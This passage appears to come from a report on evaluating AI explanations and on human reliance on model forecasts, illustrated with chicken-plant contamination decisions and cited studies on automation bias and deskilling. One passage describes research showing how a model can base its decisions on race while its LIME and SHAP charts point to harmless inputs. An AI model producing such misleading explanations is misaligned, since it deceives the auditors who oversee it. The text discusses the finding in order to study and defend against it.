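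Like SHAP, removal tests need substitute values, and unrealistic ones can change the forecast by themselves. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe an alternative from Hooker and colleagues called remove and retrain. The developer refits the model with and without the inputs that the explanation ranked highest, and compares the results. Krishna and colleagues object that people often need explanations for models they can't access, as when a plant rents one from a vendor. The refitted model is also a different model, so if it learns to use humidity in place of condensation, its accuracy may hardly fall even though the original relied on condensation.

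A more drastic test is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this to a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. They replaced its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers, working back from the output through 17 blocks of the network. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM kept producing practically the same heat maps, so their maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Plain gradients measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers.

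With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several of the network's blocks, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The outline remained because the method multiplies the network's response by the image itself. A person looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for a sound explanation.

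Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as relevant. If a plant can refit its model, it can run this test by shuffling the laboratory results among past batches. If the charts still show the same reasons for the same batches, those reasons don't come from any link between the inputs and contamination.

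Passing the sanity check shows only that an explanation depends on what the model learned. A method that turned the weights into meaningless colours would also pass. Failing is also less conclusive than first thought. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images used, and that Guided Backprop passes a modified version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that some of the change in the maps may be noise, because random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. The test is still useful for ruling out methods, since *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that some methods that fail it do very well on other measures. Developers of new image models still use it, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*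 (2025).

Developers can also test explanations on a task they have built so that they know which inputs matter. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a faithful saliency map should highlight a different object for each network, and the maps did. A food plant could simulate 10,000 batches in which contamination depends only on swab results and temperature, fit a model, and check whether the explanations attribute its forecasts to anything else.

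However, the developer then knows what caused contamination in the simulated data, which may differ from what the fitted model uses. In the earlier example of the optical sensor, an explanation that attributes the forecast to the meat's glow correctly describes the model but not what contaminated the chicken. The developer has to decide in advance whether to test explanations against what the model uses or against what caused the contamination. A method that succeeds on simulated batches may also fail on real ones, for which the true reasons are usually unavailable, as Krishna and colleagues note.

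Stability is easier to test. Suppose the plant's thermometer is accurate to about half a degree. If changing a reading from 6.0°C to 6.2°C leaves the forecast at 8% but moves temperature from first place in the chart to fourth, the change in ranking is noise. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) reports that Ghorbani and colleagues found that some methods' explanations can change sharply after a small change in the input, even when the model's prediction stays the same. Because some SHAP programs sample at random, the developer should also run the explanation several times on identical data.

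A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model. Edge-tracing software is very stable, and so is a program that attributes every forecast to the drains, but neither reflects how the model works. A faithful explanation should also change where the model does, such as around 5°C if the model has a bump there. The developer therefore has to check how much the forecasts changed as well as how much the explanations did.

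### When methods disagree

A plant can run two methods on the same forecast and compare them. Here are invented results for one batch:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature, raises the forecast | Temperature, lowers the forecast |
| 2 | Positive swabs, raises | Late cleaning, raises |
| 3 | Humidity, raises | Positive swabs, raises |

Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so agreement is 67%. Only temperature has the same rank in both, and only swabs have the same direction in both, so agreement is 33% by rank and 33% by direction. No input matches on both rank and direction, so agreement is zero on the strictest measure.

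Krishna and colleagues based measures like these on interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often found disagreements between methods. Nearly all thought the sizes of the numbers could not be compared across methods, but they expected the main inputs, their order and their direction to match. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. Agreement was generally worse for a credit dataset with 20 inputs than for a criminal justice dataset with seven. For news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect). The correlation between two methods that score single pixels was almost zero.

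Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know which to choose. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Two explanation methods can disagree about a forecast and both be right, because some methods report how sensitive the forecast is to an input, while others report how far the input moved the forecast from a baseline. In a linear model, a plain gradient gives temperature its weight, and SHAP gives it the weight times the difference between the store's temperature and the average. If the store is colder than average, the two results have opposite signs, and both are correct. A food safety officer has to choose the method that answers her question, and she can't determine which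 one does by checking whether the methods agree.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods that fill in missing values in the same unrealistic way can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training can no longer serve as an independent check on the explanations.

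A developer can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can base its decisions on race while its LIME and SHAP charts point mainly to harmless inputs, and that LIME is easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. But an inspectorate that wants to know whether a vendor's model penalises small exporters should compare the model's forecasts for real shipments that differ only in the size of the exporter, rather than rely on the vendor's charts.

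### Do people understand it?

Testers often check understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do. For example, they might show an officer the explanation for a batch stored at 6°C and ask what the forecast would have been at 5°C. The right answer may be that she can't tell, because two models with the same SHAP value can respond to cooling in opposite ways, as models A and B did earlier. If testers accept only a number, they reward her for reading more into the chart than it shows.

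Being able to predict a model's output is also different from knowing when to follow it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of models with few inputs, but were no more or less willing to follow those models. Showing people too much of a model's workings could overload them and make them more likely to follow its mistakes.

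Another approach is to plant errors and see who finds them. Kaur and colleagues did this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each used either SHAP or the charts that come with an additive model to explore how a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as if a program had filled in missing values. The charts then showed a spike in predicted income at 38.

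Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about the ages. One who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. A quality manager faces the same problem when missing humidity readings have been filled in.

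Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score in a chart for a single prediction measured, and more than half did not understand it at all. The researchers showed some of them charts with swapped labels, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were about as likely as the others to find the explanations reasonable and to think the model ready for use. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models, although the two tools also differ in design. Food safety officers will probably find the scores at least as hard to read, but they may be better at spotting the planted errors because they know what a normal humidity reading looks like.

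The easiest test to run is a satisfaction scale, which asks people to rate how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation seems. Raees and Papangelis found ratings of some kind in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ratings have some value, since people in Kaur and colleagues' survey who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately. But those with more experience of machine learning were slightly less confident that the explanations were reasonable, so a high average rating may partly reflect inexperience.

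Buçinca and colleagues (2020) examined both kinds of shortcut in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. They found that neither people's performance on a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation, nor their ratings predicted how well they made actual decisions with the model's help. This makes sense because people can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right, which they need to know to make a good decision. An officer who has learned that high humidity leads to a high forecast can predict the forecast accurately and still trust it when the humidity sensor is broken.

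### Do people make better decisions with it?

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer both before and after seeing the model's answer. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the model's answer when their first answer was wrong and the model's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it was right and the model's was wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about half used these measures and 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions.

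Here is an invented trial with 42 disagreements in each condition:

| | Forecast only | Forecast and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrong at first, model right: she switches | 21 of 30 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Officer right at first, model wrong: she keeps her answer | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Final decision correct | 27 of 42 (64%) | 28 of 42 (67%) |

The explanations improved accuracy slightly. But suppose that in every one of these cases the officer wanted to hold the batch and the model recommended releasing it. Then the 30 batches the model was right about were clean, and the other 12 were contaminated. With explanations, the officer releases three more clean batches and two more contaminated ones. If holding a clean batch does 1 unit of harm and releasing a contaminated one does 50, the explanations prevent 3 units of harm and cause 100. They do more harm than good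 whenever releasing a contaminated batch is more than 1.5 times as bad as holding a clean one.

The table also shows how this happened. She took the model's advice in 27 of the 42 cases when she saw only the forecast, and in 32 when she also saw explanations. She followed right advice more often than wrong advice, by 20 percentage points without explanations but only 13 with them. So the explanations made her more willing to follow the model and worse at telling when to follow it.

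If the officer had wanted to release the batches and the model had recommended holding them, the same counts would mean that the officer caught three more contaminated batches and needlessly held two others. That would be an excellent result. A trial report therefore has to count missed hazards and false alarms separately.

Even then, the two measures don't show what she should have done. In the first version, 12 of the 42 disputed batches (29%) were contaminated, far above the plant's 2% threshold, so without better evidence she should have held all of them. That would have cost 30 units, while her actual decisions cost 309 units without explanations (9 needless holds and 6 missed hazards) and 406 with them. Yet holding every batch would have given her a relative AI reliance of 0%, which looks like stubbornness, and only 12 correct decisions out of 42.

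The measures also leave out every case in which the person and the model agreed at first. Suppose the officer and the model would both release a batch, but the explanation shows that the humidity reading is missing. The officer then inspects the line, finds condensation and holds the batch. If the batch is contaminated, the explanation has prevented a serious error that neither measure counts.

A difference between 6 and 4 cases out of 12 could easily be chance. To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 33%, a trial needs about 130 such cases in each condition, and more if many come from the same few officers. Officers may also behave differently in the trial than at work, where they would usually see the forecast before forming their own judgement.

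### How much could an explanation help?

An explanation can fail because people ignore it or because they had nothing to gain from it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) separates these possibilities by comparing people with a hypothetical decision maker who makes the best possible use of the available information.

The method can be applied to the chicken plant's 10,000 batches, of which 100 are contaminated. The unit of cost is again one needless hold, and a missed hazard costs 50 units.

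1. Find the baseline, which is the best result for someone who knows only the base rate. Releasing everything costs 100 × 50 = 5,000, and holding everything costs 9,900. The baseline is therefore 5,000.
2. Find the benchmark, which is the best result for someone who uses all the information about each batch. If the model's flags capture everything the data can reveal, the best policy is to hold the 585 flagged batches. That means 495 needless holds and 10 missed hazards, which cost 995. Good use of the data is worth up to 4,005.
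3. Find out what people already achieve without the explanation. Suppose the officers see the forecasts and hold 80 contaminated batches and 600 clean ones. Their decisions cost 600 + 20 × 50 = 1,600, so there is room to save 605.
4. Randomly give some officers the explanation and compare the results. If their costs come to 1,450, the explanation has saved 150, about a quarter of what was possible.

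If the third step had shown that the plant could save at most 20, the plant would have had no reason to run the trial. Officers may also know things that the data doesn't include, such as a drain repair. Guo and colleagues would then add the officers' decisions to the information used to calculate the benchmark, and use the new benchmark if it is better.

They also prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the forecast can't help the imaginary decision maker, who already uses all the information in them. It can only help people who don't use all the information in front of them. But the imaginary decision maker also knows exactly how every input and forecast relates to contamination. A real officer doesn't, so an explanation can still tell her something new.

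Guo and colleagues use the same framework to dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to let people verify the answer, and they are right to do so. A notice that the model has often been wrong since the plant replaced the slicer doesn't let an officer verify any forecast, but it can lead her to rely more on her own knowledge.

One demonstration used hospital records and chest X-rays to study the decision whether to order a biopsy. Correctly ordering one scored 1, ordering one needlessly scored 0, and not ordering one scored 0.5. Perfect use of the information would have raised the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Similar past cases contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP explanations did, but every type of explanation contained much less than the full records. The "doctors' decisions" came from a program that applied rules to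 radiology reports, so the example illustrates the method but does not show how doctors behave.

They also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews, with a more surprising result. LIME highlights on the important words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlights on random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with faithfulness. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, and the analysis showed that the explanations contained almost no information people hadn't already used. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this, although they already knew the results when they applied it.

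### Testing an explanation at a real plant

Some of these tests take much more work than others, so a plant should start with the ones that need only a computer and involve its staff once an explanation has passed them.

1. **Work out what there is to gain.** The plant writes down the decision, the possible actions and the cost of each error, and uses past batches to compare the officers' results with the benchmark. Past decisions are often enough for this, provided the plant tested the batches regardless of the forecast.
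2. **Check the explanation against the model.** The developer removes inputs, repeats the explanation on identical data, adds realistic measurement error, and refits the model on shuffled laboratory results. For any input that might change a decision, someone also enters a different value and reads off the new forecast. An explanation that fails these tests may still help people, as the random highlights did, but the plant should not present it as the model's reasons.
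3. **Test whether the staff can read it.** The officers who will use the explanation say in their own words what one bar means, and look for planted faults, such as a dead sensor or a swab result from before the last deep clean. Their satisfaction ratings can help to improve the layout, but should not decide whether the plant adopts the explanation.
4. **Run a trial on past batches.** Officers judge old batches whose true condition the plant knows. Chance decides whether they see the forecast alone, the forecast with the explanation, or the forecast with a dummy explanation that looks similar but contains nothing useful. The dummy shows whether the content matters or only the extra attention. The plant has to include far more missed hazards than the ten in 10,000 that occur naturally, and then weight the results back to the true rates. Officers who meet so many errors may become more suspicious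 than they would be at work, so the trial could underestimate over-reliance.
5. **Keep measuring in use.** The plant records each forecast, explanation and decision, and tests some batches at random, including ones that the model and the officer both thought safe. After a change to the model, the line or the display, it repeats the second and third steps, and repeats the trial if the change is large.

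## Why people follow wrong forecasts

People who decide with a model's help usually do better than they would alone, but often worse than the model would have done without them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance varies between participants. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

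When the AI alone did better than people alone, people using the AI scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone, but when people alone did better, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher with the AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, and about the birds 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

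Simple arithmetic explains the shortfall with the hotel reviews. When a question has only two possible answers, overriding right advice always produces an error, and overriding wrong advice always corrects one. As shares of all cases:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy − right advice overridden + wrong advice overridden

People got 69% of cases right, but they would have got 73% by following the AI every time. They must have overridden right advice more often than wrong advice, by four cases in 100. The same is true whenever people advised by an AI do worse than the AI alone on this kind of task, so under-reliance deserves as much attention as over-reliance.

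The averages hide very large differences between experiments, and most of the experiments counted every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues say it may be worth involving people who catch rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Food plants face errors of this kind. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison between people with AI help and people alone, so the true benefit of that help may be smaller than 0.64.

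### What explanations add to the forecast

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examined explanations more directly by comparing people who saw a prediction and an explanation with people who saw only the prediction. Across 7,706 participants, the explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If one standard deviation is 10 percentage points of accuracy, that is about one more correct decision in 100. Compared with no help, a prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit probably came from the prediction.

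Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each of the 33 studies for risk of bias, the chance that flaws in design or reporting distorted the result. Typical flaws were failing to describe how the researchers assigned people to groups, or excluding participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They added 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, which chance could explain.

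Choosing a different kind of explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag's analysis covers only tasks in which people chose among fixed answers. Some people in the prediction-only groups also saw a confidence score, which may have made explanations look less useful than they are. An average near zero can also occur when explanations help in some cases and mislead in others.

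### Looking less

Automation bias has been a concern in aviation since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the computer responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

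An omission error is failing to act because the computer gave no warning, for example if the manager of the chicken plant released an unflagged batch while water was dripping onto the slicer. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction from the computer, for example if she held a clean batch because of a flag that the plant's own records contradict. Omission errors are harder to prevent because nothing prompts her to look, and an explanation shown only with flags can't help her with them.

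People are partly right to check less when a model doesn't flag a problem. Of the 9,415 batches that the chicken model doesn't flag in a year, 10 are contaminated. If releasing a contaminated batch is 50 times as bad as needlessly holding a clean one, a perfect check of an unflagged batch prevents, on average, only about 0.05 times the harm of a needless hold (50 × 10/9,415). A manager can reasonably decide not to swab every unflagged batch.

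She may also stop noticing evidence that takes no effort to gather. Suppose a dripping ceiling is 20 times as likely above a contaminated unflagged batch as above a clean one. Seeing the drip raises the probability of contamination from 0.1% to 2.1%, just above the 2% threshold for holding the batch. If she has stopped looking at the ceiling, she will miss this reason to hold the batch.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. In experiments with 731 people, mostly on mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. They didn't help when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance.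 These results support Fok and Weld's emphasis on verification, and suggest that a manager will ignore a chart if interpreting it takes longer than walking to the slicer to check.

### Starting from the model's number

A number can influence people's estimates even when it gives no information about the answer, an effect known as anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

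A forecast contains information, so moving towards it is often right, and that makes anchoring hard to recognise. The officer with the drain repair should start from the model's 8%, but she may adjust it too little. If her evidence justifies 30% but she stops at 15% because that already feels like a big departure from the forecast, she will stay below her threshold of 20% and release the batch.

People can also anchor on their own first answer. In a study by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, students with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched 82% of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 36% of the time. This is sensible if confidence reflects accuracy, but an officer who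 is confident about a batch will resist a forecast that disagrees, whether or not the forecast is right.

### Reasons that persuade whether or not the forecast is right

An explanation helps someone reject a wrong forecast only if it is less convincing when the forecast is wrong. Many explanations are just as convincing either way. For example, "condensation above the slicer" sounds like a good reason to expect contamination even when the batch below turns out to be clean. If explanations make every forecast more convincing, people will follow more wrong forecasts as well as more right ones.

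Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer by showing students the AI's answer first and the explanation second. The students solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after also seeing either a written explanation or a heat map. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation therefore made them more confident without improving their accuracy, although the rise in confidence was small and 27 people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

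In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanation was meant to be. They asked 320 online volunteers to judge either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

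None of the explanations significantly affected accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and the persuasive explanation had a similar but weaker effect. Extreme persuasion slowed people down without clearly increasing reliance, perhaps because they distrusted the exaggerated language. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased how often people followed the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as its right ones, which would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If it is right, asking a language model to write in a neutral tone will not prevent explanations from increasing reliance on wrong predictions.

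In a third experiment, explanations improved accuracy by leading people to follow right advice more often, but did not help them reject wrong advice, a result that should worry food plant managers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each car's photographs and specifications and gave advice that was right 75% of the time. People followed right advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

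Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points because the AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong advice. People who simply agreed with the AI more often would have improved in the same way. If the AI had been right less often than the people it advised, agreeing with it more often could have made them less accurate.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. They had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but people still took agreement as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for those who didn't see them) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed,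 showing them made almost no difference.

A plant manager could follow a wrong forecast because the software shows that "the camera and the swab history agree". The two assessments can share a mistake if they come from one model, or from models trained on the same past batches. The manager would need to know how often they had agreed and been wrong.

There is also good evidence that explanations can help. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. Students who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its written reasoning were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI alone. The students who saw the reasoning followed the AI's right answers more often (89.2% versus 62.5%) and also corrected its wrong ones more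 often (47.5% versus 27.5%).

With only 20 students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. It likely occurs because everything needed to judge an LSAT argument is on the page, so a student can find the step that doesn't follow, whereas a forecast about chicken depends on things that nobody has written down. Cohen and colleagues suggest another reason, that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, and their experiments can't distinguish between the two. Even with the reasoning in front of them, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

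### Sharing the blame with the model

People may also follow a forecast they believe is wrong. In the earlier example, the officer thinks a batch has a 30% chance of contamination, but the model puts it at 8%. For the company, a wrong release is four times as bad as a needless hold, so the plant should release a batch only if its chance of contamination is below 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The model's estimate is below that threshold, while the officer's is above it.

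Her own incentives may differ. If she holds the batch and it is clean, she has to explain why she overrode the model and wasted 20,000. If she releases it and it is contaminated, she can point to the 8%. Suppose she can shift enough of the blame to the model that a wrong release is only twice as bad for her as a needless hold. Her personal threshold is then 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, and she releases the batch. She understands both the forecast and her own evidence, so no explanation of the model would change her decision.

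Flags give a manager the opposite incentive, which is to hold the batch. If she releases a flagged batch and it turns out to be contaminated, she has nobody to share the blame with, and the record will show that she was warned. She may therefore hold flagged batches even when she has good evidence that they are clean. In the chicken plant this errs on the side of safety, but her knowledge goes unused.

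Junior staff are probably also more likely to follow a wrong forecast. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 health professionals worried that AI could present wrong conclusions with great confidence. One consultant surgeon said that if the answer is wrong, "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it." The interviews didn't test whether junior doctors behave this way. But a new employee at a food plant who has to phone a manager before she can stop a shipment has an obvious reason to accept a forecast that the shipment is safe.

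### Rejecting right forecasts

Mishra and colleagues' participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all cases. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. By the earlier formula, their accuracy was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7, or 63.9%, so on average they would have done better if they had never overridden the AI.

Seeing a model make mistakes can make people abandon it even when it is better than they are. In a series of experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

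In food safety, false alarms will probably cause most of this distrust. Only 15% of the chicken model's flags are right, so the chance that ten flags in a row are all false is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A manager who has just held ten clean batches may reasonably feel the model is useless, although it is working as it should. If she ignores it and releases everything, the yearly harm rises from the equivalent of 995 needless holds to 5,000, using the same ratio of 50 to 1.

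A miss deserves a more careful response. Suppose a customer's laboratory finds Listeria in a batch that the model didn't flag. A working model misses 10% of contaminated batches, so this will happen sometimes. Suppose also that a broken humidity sensor would make it miss 50%, and that the manager had put the chance of a broken sensor at 2%. The miss is five times as likely if the sensor is broken, so that chance rises to about 9%:

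Odds before the miss: 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.020

Odds after the miss: 0.020 × 5 ≈ 0.10

That is a good reason to test the sensor today but a poor one to disregard the model. An explanation could help by showing how much the humidity reading influenced the forecast.

The manager often finds out that a flag was false, because she can test the batches she holds, but she rarely finds out that an all-clear was false. Over time, she will learn to doubt the flags and trust the all-clears. Both habits make her more likely to release contaminated food, the first through under-reliance on the model and the second through over-reliance. A plant won't detect this if it measures only how often its staff agree with the model, because the drop in agreement with flags and the rise in agreement with all-clears cancel out.

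### Do professionals do better?

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong forecasts, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified about 20% correctly and very experienced ones about 46%.

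Explanations don't seem to compensate for this. Before their study of withheld predictions, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and without AI they were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps of the chest X-ray.

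For some cases, the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw heat maps, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray and should have warned them. The difference of about 2 points could easily be chance. Clinicians with more training in reading heat maps might have noticed the problem, but most hospitals and food plants will have to work with staff who haven't had that training.

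*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a trial with specialists that gave a similar result for a sound model. In the trial, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and the further rise to 88.5% with the heat maps was not statistically significant. Even the first gain may not be due to the predictions, because the order was fixed and people may do better on a second look without any help. With accuracy already at 87.7%, the heat maps also had little room to improve it.

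The most encouraging evidence comes from a working child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score computed from the county's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examthe workers' decisions during a period when a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs, making some of the scores wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

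They did this without an explanation of the score, but they had independent evidence. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the model didn't use, and they could look up the family's history themselves. If a caller described a serious injury and the screen showed a low score, the mismatch was obvious. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also had information about the patient besides the model's output, but a written case provides much less information than a live call and a records system that a worker uses every day.

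The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it compared the wrong scores with corrected scores, which are also forecasts and can't show whether a child was really in danger. The workers also followed some of the wrong scores. Still, the study suggests that a food plant may gain more by giving managers easy access to swab records and the production floor than by adding another chart about the model. An inspector who sees only the model's output, or a summary of the same data, lacks this extra information to check the forecast against.

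### Losing the skill to disagree

A person can only override a forecast well if she can still judge the case without it. If she relies on the model for most judgments, she gets less practice, and new staff may never learn to judge cases themselves.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

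A drop of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that lost skill caused it. The examinations weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. Critics also pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, which could have left the doctors tired or rushed, and that three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it beforehand. If the AI helped at all, something besides dependence on it had probably changed too.

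A milder explanation is that the doctors kept their skill but had got used to searching less carefully, because on other days the AI flagged anything suspicious. That would be automation bias carrying over to work done without automation, and it would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. A food plant can easily test for this by asking managers each month to judge some batches without the forecast and tracking how well they do.

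### From online volunteers to experts

Most experiments on explanations used volunteers or students. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that experts behave like volunteers. The experiments also differed in their tasks and in the accuracy of the AI, and either could hide a real difference.

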